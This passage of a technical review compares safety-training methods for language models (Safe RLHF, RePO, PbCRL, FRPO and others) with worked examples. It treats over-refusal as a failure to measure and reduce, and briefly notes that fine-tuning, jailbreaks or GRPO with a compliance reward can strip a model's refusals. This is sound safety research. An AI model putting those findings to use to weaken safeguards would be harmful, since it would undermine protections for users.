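The way annotators express their preferences also affects training. In another test, crowdworkers gave one overall preference for each pair of responses instead of ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for separate helpfulness rankings and 66.53% for safety. PPO training on the overall preferences made the model much more helpful, but improved harmlessness far less than training on separate rankings did.

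### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on harm during training. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore put the limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathcal J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal J_C(\theta)\le 0,\qquad \mathcal J_R=\mathbb E[R(y,x)],\quad \mathcal J_C=\mathbb E[C(y,x)]+d.$$

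The safety margin $d$ was 0 in the first of the three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so the later rounds required an average cost of −3 or lower.

A standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\big[-\mathcal J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. The multiplier follows the rule

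$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\mathcal J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs provides the estimate of $\mathcal J_C$. With $d=3$, $\alpha=0.04$ and $\lambda=1$, an average cost of −1 breaks the limit by 2 points and raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. An average cost of −5 is 2 points inside the limit and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.92. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

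PPO updates the policy, with separate advantages for reward and cost. Leaving out the clipping, each token's combined advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\frac{\hat A^{R}_t-\lambda\,\hat A^{C}_t}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a token in a harmful answer has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +3. The combined advantage is +0.33 at $\lambda=0.5$, so PPO makes the token more likely, but −0.5 at $\lambda=1$, so PPO makes it less likely. Half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, so after the division by $1+\lambda$ the penalty has the same weight for every $\lambda$.

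After three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) was higher than Alpaca-7B's by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 points for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. These gains came from the whole procedure, which included new red-team prompts and new preference data, so they don't measure the effect of the constraint alone. The test prompts also focused on safety. The higher helpfulness rating on them suggests that the model gave more than bare refusals, but it doesn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

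The comparison with fixed weights is a closer test of the constraint. After one round, Safe RLHF did better than fixed weights of 1 and 2, the best two of the seven tested. But at any given moment $\lambda$ is a weight like $\nu$. If training settled at $\lambda=1.4$, a fixed weight of 1.4 would have the same ideal policy, and Dai and colleagues tested nothing between 1 and 2. The result shows that Safe RLHF can find a good balance without a search over weights, but it is weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have worked as well.

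The method would also work with GRPO. A developer could compute $R-\lambda C$ for each response, standardise these scores within the group, and update $\lambda$ from the average cost as before. Standardising reward and cost separately, as GDPO does, would be riskier, because $\lambda$ would no longer fix how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm.

### Safe on average, unsafe in particular cases

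If a model gives three responses with costs of −3, −3 and +5, their average is −0.33, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the third response is unsafe. Safe RLHF would then lower $\lambda$. With a margin of $d=3$, these costs would violate the constraint, but costs of −9, −9 and +5, which average −4.33, would still satisfy it. The policy can therefore offset harmful answers by being even more cautious where it is already safe.

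Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Their solution, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[R(y,x)-\lambda\,\max(C(y,x),0)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The three costs become 0, 0 and 5, which average 1.67. The average is zero only if every response is safe. Because it is never negative, $\lambda$ can only rise during training, and Peng and colleagues set an upper limit on $\lambda$.

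RePO, a variant of PPO, applies this idea indirectly. It estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, but uses the cost advantage only for unsafe responses. The update for a safe response therefore depends on helpfulness alone, which can count against a refusal. Suppose a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3, a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 3, and PPO's critics predict 0 for both reward and cost. At $\lambda=1$, both responses get an advantage of −1, so the update favours neither. At $\lambda=4$, the refusal still gets −1 but the harmful answer gets −2.2, so probability shifts towards refusing. Safe RLHF would already favour the refusal at $\lambda=1$, giving it +1 and the harmful answer −1. RePO favours the refusal only once $\lambda$ is large enough, which should happen as long as unsafe answers keep appearing and the upper limit on $\lambda$ isn't too low.

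In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the constraint on average cost did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The table shows their main results, including the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 each rated unsafe. The last column gives the change in the average helpfulness reward. SACPO is a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

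| Model | Training | Unsafe, cost model (%) | Unsafe, GPT-4 (%) | Average cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 56.0 | 76.3 | 6.24 | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 9.4 | 48.8 | −12.50 | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | 19.3 | 40.5 | −8.32 | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 3.9 | 28.0 | −13.85 | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT only | 58.4 | 78.0 | 7.51 | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 23.3 | 54.1 | −6.92 | −1.20 |
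| | SACPO | 46.3 | 75.1 | 4.12 | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 8.5 | 31.4 | −12.43 | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's results on Llama show safety compensation. The average cost was far below zero, but the cost model rated nearly a quarter of the responses unsafe. The Llama comparison is also fairer than the Alpaca-7B one, because Peng and colleagues trained the models for every method themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they appear to have used models that the Safe RLHF and SACPO teams had already released.

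RePO had the fewest unsafe responses according to both judges, but it also had the lowest average cost. Safe RLHF with a stricter limit might have closed part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring negative costs. The cost model used for evaluation had also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's verdicts are more informative. GPT-4 still judged 31.4% of the Llama model's responses unsafe after RePO. The two judges mostly evaluated responses to different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. The small rise in reward is some evidence that RePO didn't teach the model to refuse everything, but the comparison includes no over-refusal rate.

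GRPO could use RePO's objective more directly than PPO does, because GRPO needs only one score for each response. With $\lambda=2$, the refusal in the earlier example would score −1 and the harmful answer −5, so the refusal would get a higher advantage than the harmful answer in any group containing both.

### Cost models that underestimate severe harm

A limit on average cost also fails if the cost model underestimates the worst responses. If the third response's true cost is +9, the true average is +1, which exceeds the limit. If the cost model estimates that response's cost at +5, the estimated average is −0.33 and the policy is treated as safe during training.

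Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that cost models trained on comparisons tend to make this mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss teaches a model to rank responses, and a correct ranking doesn't require correct distances between them. Their method, PbCRL, changes the part of the loss that uses safe and unsafe labels. For an unsafe response with estimated cost $\hat C$, the loss becomes

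$$-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta),\qquad \delta>0,$$

where the usual loss has $\delta=0$. At an estimated cost of 0.5, the usual loss pushes the estimate up with a gradient of size 0.38. With $\delta=1$, the size is 0.62, so training raises the costs of unsafe responses further above zero. A second new term rewards the cost model for spreading its scores out, which gives the policy clearer differences to learn from.

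Most of the evidence for PbCRL comes from simulated robots and driving. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, a policy trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model had a true cost of 26.97, while one trained with PbCRL had 18.50. The language-model test, which Li and colleagues call preliminary, used Llama-3.2-1B and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare responses.

| Training | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Harmlessness win rate (%) | Average reward | Average cost |
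|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with reward only | 72.5 | 60.7 | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4 | 76.5 | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7 | 82.1 | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Both constrained methods were judged more harmless than PPO trained on the reward alone, as expected. They also got higher helpfulness rewards, which is harder to explain. A constraint can't raise the highest reward a policy could reach, so PPO probably had worse settings or needed more training. That could also partly explain why it was judged less harmless.

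PbCRL's lead over Safe RLHF is also uncertain. The average costs differ by only 0.06, although the harmlessness win rates differ by 5.6 points. The table gives neither a harmful-response rate nor an over-refusal rate. PbCRL changes the cost model rather than the policy update, so a developer could use it with PPO or GRPO.

### A penalty for needless refusals

A developer can also penalise over-refusal directly. For InvThink, which uses GRPO, Kim and colleagues tested a version of the reward that subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a prompt that a judge considers safe:

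$$R_{\mathrm{cal}}=R_{\mathrm{safety}}-0.3\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{refusal of a safe prompt}].$$

On Qwen3-8B, the penalty reduced the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 36.1% to 32.0%, which Kim and colleagues describe as a modest drop in over-refusal. The refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 92.7% to 92.0%, and the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT stayed at zero.

A larger penalty for refusing harmless requests might not help much under GRPO. Suppose a harmless request gets one useful answer and three refusals. A moderation system may rate the useful answer as slightly risky and score it 0.95, while the refusals score 1. Without a penalty, GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −1.73 and each refusal +0.58. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the refusals' scores to 0.7 and reverses the signs. A penalty of 0.1 would produce the same advantages as 0.3, because GRPO divides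 by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The size of the penalty matters only if it has to outweigh other differences in score.

The larger obstacle may be groups that contain no useful answer. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on refusals alone left the model refusing 98% of XSTest's safe prompts. At that rate, 92% of groups of four would contain only refusals, and the penalty would lower all four scores equally and cancel out. Training on useful answers to harmless prompts during the warm-up would address this more directly. PPO could use the same penalty, but the penalty's size would matter more because PPO doesn't rescale scores within each prompt.

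InvThink had little effect on reasoning. The model trained with the full method averaged 0.63 on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for the original model and 0.56 after ordinary SFT on safety data. These figures come from a single seed, so they are weak evidence that the method removes the safety tax, the loss of ability that safety training can cause.

### Answering the safe part of a harmful request

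A refusal also withholds harmless information. *WALKSAFE*, by Pan, Tian and colleagues, trains models to answer the safe part of a harmful request. DeepSeek-R1 first breaks the request into entities and the relations between them. The method scores the risk of each relation, using random walks through the resulting graph to find risky combinations, and removes the riskiest relations. It then writes a safer request from what remains.

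After a supervised warm-up, the model generates one group of responses to the original request and another to the safer version. The reward adds scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and format. The training algorithm, Bi-GRPO, calculates the usual advantage within each group and a second one from the difference between paired responses in the two groups:

$$\Delta_j=R^{\mathrm{safe}}_j-R^{\mathrm{orig}}_j,\qquad \hat A^{\mathrm{inter}}_j=\frac{\Delta_j-\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}.$$

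The final advantage is the average of the two. Pan and colleagues say that the comparison between groups teaches the model to prefer the safer responses, but the formula doesn't clearly do that, because subtracting the mean removes any lead that the safer group has as a whole. If all four responses to the safer request score 2, and those to the original score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the new advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The four equally good responses get different advantages, depending only on which responses to the original request they were paired with.

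Bi-GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO in experiments that measured harm as the average of six toxicity scores, where lower is better, and helpfulness with a reward model.

| Model | Harm, GRPO | Harm, Bi-GRPO | Helpfulness, GRPO | Helpfulness, Bi-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.45 | 6.80 | 1.02 | 2.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.06 | 15.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.41 | 3.25 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

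Most of the benefit was in helpfulness. A likely reason is that the loss, as Pan and colleagues write it, trains the model on the responses to the safer request. Like Beacon's safe examples, these responses show the model good answers that it might not find by itself. Keeping them but dropping the comparison between groups would test whether the comparison contributes anything.

The toxicity scores also miss some kinds of harm, since polite, clear instructions for making a weapon could score low. All the test prompts were toxic, so the results don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. PPO could also train on answers to rewritten requests, but it doesn't compare groups of responses, so it would need a different form of the second advantage.

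### Rules and graded answers

OpenAI has developed two other alternatives to simply refusing or complying. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues wrote short statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology, judges the user or provides disallowed content. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of these estimates becomes a reward. Which statements should be true depends on the request. The model being trained should refuse briefly when asked for help with a crime, refuse sympathetically when a message is about self-harm, and answer harmless requests.

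The team added this reward to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness, then used PPO. The resulting model had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback about safety. The score combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding over-refusal, so it doesn't show how much each type of error changed. GRPO could use the same reward, and the separate statements would help distinguish between refusals when every response in a group refuses.

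OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safe-completion training, which is based on the safety and helpfulness of the response instead of a decision about whether to refuse the request. The reward is the response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Suppose a plain refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a full harmful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a general answer without dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Their rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.57, so training favours the general answer. This suits subjects such as biology and computer security, where a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends.

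OpenAI reports that this approach made models safer and more helpful, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Higher helpfulness suggests fewer needless refusals, but it doesn't directly measure over-refusal. Both PPO and GRPO could use the product as their reward. But if every response in a GRPO group is completely unsafe, all the products are zero, and so are the advantages.

### Changing the gradient instead of the reward

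Even with a good reward, a safety update can damage reasoning if it changes parameters that reasoning depends on. To address this, Sun and colleagues' SAVeR², which trains with GRPO and four separate rewards, removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

The calculation is easiest to follow with two parameters. Let $g_s$ be the direction that improves safety fastest and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning fastest. A small step along $g_s$ harms reasoning if $g_s\cdot g_r$ is negative. Any $g_s$ can be split into a part parallel to $g_r$ and a part at right angles to it:

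$$g_s=a\,g_r+g_\perp,\qquad a=\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}.$$

If $a$ is negative, the parallel part causes all of the harm to reasoning, and the method keeps only $g_\perp=g_s-a\,g_r$. For example, if $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, then $g_s\cdot g_r=-2$, $a=-0.5$ and $g_\perp=(0,2)$. A small step of size $\eta$ along the original safety gradient $g_s$ would improve safety by $5\eta$ and reduce reasoning by $2\eta$. The same step along $g_\perp$ improves safety by $4\eta$ and leaves reasoning unchanged.

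This protection holds only for small steps, and only to the extent that the reasoning examples in the batch represent the abilities the developer wants to keep. SAVeR²'s near-perfect StrongREJECT results on its larger models reflect the rewards, prompt selection and warm-up as well as the projection, and they don't measure over-refusal. The projection is applied after the algorithm computes the gradients, so it would work equally well with PPO.

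Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) tries to protect general abilities more strictly. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be inputs to that layer from general tasks such as mathematics. If an update $\Delta$ to the weights satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then $(W+\Delta)K=WK$, and the layer's outputs for those inputs don't change. To get such an update, NSPO multiplies the safety gradient by a matrix that removes every direction found in $K$.

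Suppose all the general inputs are multiples of $(1,0)$ and one row of the safety gradient is $(3,2)$. The projection turns this row into $(0,2)$. An update by this new row leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged and changes the output for a harmful prompt with input $(1,1)$ by 2 instead of 5. The update still improves safety to first order, because the inner product of $G$ and $GP$ is $\|GP\|^2$, which can't be negative.

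NSPO reportedly improved safety without reducing accuracy in mathematics, coding or instruction following, which suggests that most of the safety tax is avoidable. General inputs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the method has to treat directions with little variation as if they had none, and its protection of general abilities is approximate. If harmful and general prompts produce nearly the same inputs to a layer, the projection also removes much of that layer's safety update. Like the projection in SAVeR², it could be used with either PPO or GRPO. Neither projection prevents over-refusal by itself, because a model can keep its mathematical ability and still learn to refuse a harmless question about killing a Python process.

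## Released models: the algorithms used and whether refusals survive later training

Most controlled experiments on refusal training use small models and a single safety dataset. Developers of widely used assistants train much larger models in many stages, and some publish which algorithm they used. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its refusals have to survive training that the developer doesn't control.

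### From PPO to a mixture of methods

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, popularised the sequence of SFT, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO. It is a weak precedent for refusal training because OpenAI asked the people labelling its training data to prioritise helpfulness to the user.

For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers ask the model for help in some conversations and try to provoke harmful answers in others. It trained preference models on comparisons from both kinds of conversation, then used PPO to raise the assistant's scores from those models. Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta first fine-tuned the chat models on the best of several sampled responses and applied PPO only in the last round. It also used written safety examples and trained the models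 to reproduce responses they had given under a safety instruction. The Llama 2 model that refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts went through all these steps, so those refusals can't be attributed to PPO alone.

OpenAI later combined PPO with rule-based rewards, but other developers moved to methods that need less compute. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used SFT and DPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 describes SFT, then DPO, then GRPO with a reward model whose criteria include harmlessness.

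Some developers don't name the algorithm they used. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions human feedback, training on written principles and training of character traits. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions reinforcement learning and safe completions. Neither card says whether the company used PPO, GRPO or another algorithm.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety training

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of GRPO in a released model. It describes the four stages in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The team first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used GRPO on reasoning tasks. The third stage was SFT on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning samples from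 the model at that point. The fourth was a second round of GRPO aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

The paper's supplement lists 66,000 general prompts for reinforcement learning and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. The harmlessness questions made up less than a tenth of all the prompts, most of which tested mathematics, code, science, logic or general helpfulness. The team trained two reward models on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about its data and the model's safety in response to peer reviewers.

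Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They report that R1 is safer when DeepSeek's external risk control system is also running. Someone who downloads the model and runs it without that system gets only the moderate level. They also warn that jailbreaks can still extract dangerous content, and that R1's reasoning can make harmful plans more practical.

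The final stage raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, but accuracy on a Chinese test of factual questions fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. In its first report on R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's weak result on the Chinese test mainly to refusals learned in safety training, and said that accuracy would otherwise have exceeded 70%. Developers rarely estimate how much their own safety training lowers accuracy, and this estimate covers only one test.

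DeepSeek made R1's smaller distilled versions by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, so they never went through the harmlessness stage. This may partly explain why two of them answered about half or more of the harmful prompts in the Beacon experiments. Their high rates of harmful responses are therefore not evidence that GRPO fails to teach refusals.

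DeepSeek chose GRPO mainly because it takes fewer computing resources and is easier to tune. In a mathematics test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the setting that controls how much PPO relies on its critic was 0.95, a common default, but came close to GRPO at 1.0. DeepSeek also argues in the supplement that long reasoning makes a critic's task harder, because a model may reverse an early conclusion later in the response. The same concern applies to a model that first plans to comply and then refuses, but the test didn't measure refusals.

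During long training runs, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but no longer ties it to its original behaviour. If the rewards discourage caution even slightly, refusals could erode over several replacements while the measured KL divergence stays small.

### Why training records can't settle the comparison

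A developer's records can show which algorithm was used, but not what would have happened with another one. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 differ in size, base model, training data, reward models and intended use. If R1 is less cautious than Llama 2, any of these differences could be responsible. Even R1's refusals may have come partly from its third training stage, which reused some of the SFT data from an earlier DeepSeek model, and those data may have contained refusals.

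Companies also adjust their training recipes many times before a release and usually publish only the version they kept. A model might be safe because its developer searched unusually thoroughly for harmful prompts, which the developer could do with either algorithm. None of the accounts above describes a controlled comparison of PPO and GRPO on refusals.

An algorithm's popularity is similarly weak evidence that it is the best one for training refusals. The move away from PPO suggests that developers can get acceptable results without a critic. But they choose an algorithm for all of post-training, in which mathematics and coding may take most of the compute, so how well it trains refusals may have had little influence on their choice.

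### How much safety is lost to poor settings

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this by training Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Before training, 0.3% of its responses to harmful prompts were highly harmful. Afterwards, the rate was between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate and batch size. The worst result came from the higher learning rate and the smallest batch size.

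Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation settings cause much of this loss. They fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another instruction dataset, and tried different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of batches combined in each update. They also tested keeping a moving average of the model's parameters. In the table, GPT-4o scores harm from 1 to 5, and lower is better. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, higher scores are better.

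| Data | Training | Harmful responses, keyword search (%) | Harm, GPT-4o | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary settings | 15.96 | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| | Best settings found | 4.62 | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| | Moving average | 2.70 | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary settings | 18.46 | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| | Best settings found | 8.08 | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| | Moving average | 3.08 | 1.052 | 5.38 |

Better settings removed more than half of the measured harm on both datasets. The percentages come from a crude search for refusal phrases, but the harm scores given by GPT-4o also fell, so the improvement is probably real. On Dolly, the model also got better at conversation, so it hadn't stayed safe merely by learning less.

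The team's explanation is that refusals depend on a narrower range of parameter values than general ability does. When they added random noise to the parameters, the model stopped refusing well before its conversation scores fell sharply. A high learning rate makes updates larger and a small batch makes them noisier, so both are more likely to move the parameters out of that range.

The choice of data also mattered, at least as much as the search over settings. When the team fine-tuned on samples from a third dataset, ORCA, the harmful-response rate stayed between 0% and 0.19%. Jailbreaks remained effective after training with the moving average. The Llama model still answered 37.25% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, a Phi model 49.35% and a Qwen model 70.55%. Some of that weakness probably existed before fine-tuning, so these rates don't show how much safety was lost.

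The moving average is also harder to explain than its results suggest. Kim and colleagues give the update as

$$\theta_{\mathrm{EMA},t}=\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{EMA},t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the newly trained parameters. Their ablation favours $\eta=0.25$. At that value, the original parameters' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten updates, so the formula can't hold a model near its starting point for a whole run. The software may have done something different. In another test, the team mixed the original parameters directly into the fine-tuned model, which also lowered the harmful-response rate and would have the effect they describe.

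### Whether the loss is avoidable in principle

Other researchers think the conflict between safety and new skills is deeper. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the gradient that preserves safety and the gradient that improves the new task tend to point in opposing directions. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well two common fine-tuning strategies can preserve both. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves a model's parameters in directions associated with danger, and proposes scoring each training example by how much it contributes to this drift.

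These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. If the two gradients conflict, every update on the new task makes the model somewhat less safe, but the learning rate, batch size and data determine how far the weights move and therefore how much safety the model loses. Well-chosen settings could keep that reduction small without eliminating the conflict. The gradient projections in SAVeR² and NSPO are based on the same idea, since they remove the part of an update that harms another ability.

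In much of this research, it is uncertain how much later training weakens refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run an experiment only once, with one choice of settings, and that different judges may label the same response differently. Earlier studies also had conflicting results on whether more passes over the data make a model more or less harmful.

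### FRPO: preparing a model for later training

Careful settings protect a model only if the person fine-tuning it uses them. Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) instead changes the original safety training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the idea that later training will move the policy $\pi_\theta$ to some nearby policy $Q$. They train $\pi_\theta$ so that even the worst such policy keeps a high reward:

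$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim Q}\big[R(y,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi_\theta)\big]\le\rho.$$

The limit $\rho$ is the maximum distance that later training may move the policy, averaged over prompts. The method applies to any later task that keeps the policy within that distance.

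The inner minimum has an exact solution. The worst nearby policy multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(-R/\lambda)$ and rescales, so it shifts probability towards low-scoring responses. Substituting this into the objective replaces the average reward for each prompt with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-R(y,x)/\lambda}\big].$$

This $\lambda$ is separate from the one in PPO's advantage formula. A small $\lambda$ makes the objective very sensitive to low scores. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average that GRPO maximises.

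Suppose one policy refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time, scoring 1, and gives a harmful answer the other 1% of the time, scoring 0. Another always gives a slightly clumsy refusal that scores 0.95. GRPO's objective ranks the first policy higher because its average score is 0.99. At $\lambda=0.2$, FRPO's objective ranks the second higher, at 0.95 against 0.82 for the first. Later training could make the first policy's rare harmful answer common. At this $\lambda$, the worst nearby version of that policy gives the harmful answer 60% of the time.

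FRPO samples groups of responses as GRPO does but weights them differently. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, it needs no extra computation. Suppose responses are scored 0 or 1, and one group of eight contains a single harmful answer while another contains a single refusal. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives those two responses equal weight. At $\lambda=0.2$, FRPO gives the harmful answer nearly seven times the weight of the refusal, and the paper's correction for small groups widens the gap. FRPO therefore seems better suited to removing occasional harmful answers than to teaching refusals on prompts that a model almost always answers. If all eight scores are equal, FRPO gets no more signal than GRPO.

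### Refusals after further SFT

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct, which has few built-in safeguards, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both FRPO and GRPO. The training set, adapted from the one in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, had 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The reward for harmful prompts combined OpenAI's moderation scores with the StrongREJECT rubric, and a helpfulness model scored responses to the harmless ones. The team tuned the KL penalty so that both methods moved the models a similar distance from their starting points. The two methods produced similar safety scores at the end of this stage.

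The team then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and averaged the results over three runs. With $\lambda=0.2$, the FRPO models kept higher refusal rates on HarmBench and lower StrongREJECT scores than the GRPO models. After training on GSM8K, the gap was larger for Mistral, whose safety fell more sharply than Qwen's. In a wider test of 48 combinations of data and settings on Mistral, FRPO preserved more of the safety reward.

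After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the Mistral model trained with FRPO solved 56.2% of the problems and the one trained with GRPO solved 55.5%, so the FRPO model didn't keep its refusals simply by failing to learn the new task. The two models' scores on general knowledge and coding were also nearly equal. The evidence on over-refusal is less direct because it comes from a helpfulness reward, not a count of refused harmless requests.

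FRPO also protected mathematical ability. After mathematics training with GRPO, a Qwen model solved 73.0% of a test set, but only 42.3% after it was fine-tuned to write code. With FRPO at $\lambda=2$, the score fell from 73.0% to 64.5%, and the model became just as good at coding. Because a program could check the mathematics answers, this result makes it less likely that FRPO's safety results merely reflect a quirk of the safety judges.

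The theory also predicts a good value for $\lambda$, roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and $\rho$ between 0.02 and 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 to 0.35, which includes the best-performing value, 0.2. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the team used the KL divergence per token for $\rho$, while the objective uses the divergence of whole responses. A 100-token response with a per-token divergence of 0.3 has a total divergence of 30.

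After fine-tuning on mathematics, a Llama 3 model trained to produce incoherent output on harmful requests stayed safer than the FRPO model, but it was less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Adding a small amount of safety data to the later fine-tuning helped FRPO models stay safe, so a developer who controls both stages can train with FRPO and then include safety data in the fine-tuning.

### Refusals after further reinforcement learning

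FRPO's advantage is less clear when the later stage is reinforcement learning for helpfulness. Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO with a helpfulness reward model to train Mistral models on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts, many of which call for long answers. Responses became longer during training. On harmful prompts, the longer responses contained more detailed harmful content, and safety declined in every model.

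Models trained using FRPO with a smaller $\lambda$ kept more of their safety but gained slightly less helpfulness than those trained using GRPO or FRPO with a larger $\lambda$. No model was better on both measures, so in this experiment FRPO let the developer choose a different balance between safety and helpfulness but didn't remove the trade-off. The general-task GRPO that followed safety mid-training had a milder effect on refusals.

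The FRPO experiments did not include PPO. FRPO's objective takes the logarithm of an average over many responses to the same prompt, so it would be difficult to estimate with PPO, which usually samples one response per prompt. A developer could sample several responses per prompt with PPO too, but would then lose one of PPO's advantages over GRPO.

FRPO also assumes that later training keeps the model close to the released version. This is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but not when someone is determined to remove the safeguards. Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that GRPO can also remove a model's refusals when the reward favours complying with harmful requests.

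### How training changes the computation of refusal

Two models can refuse equally often but compute the refusal differently, which might affect how easily it breaks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and the preference method ORPO, using base versions of three models from different families. The table shows the percentages of harmful responses on two test sets and over-refusals on XSTest.

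| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
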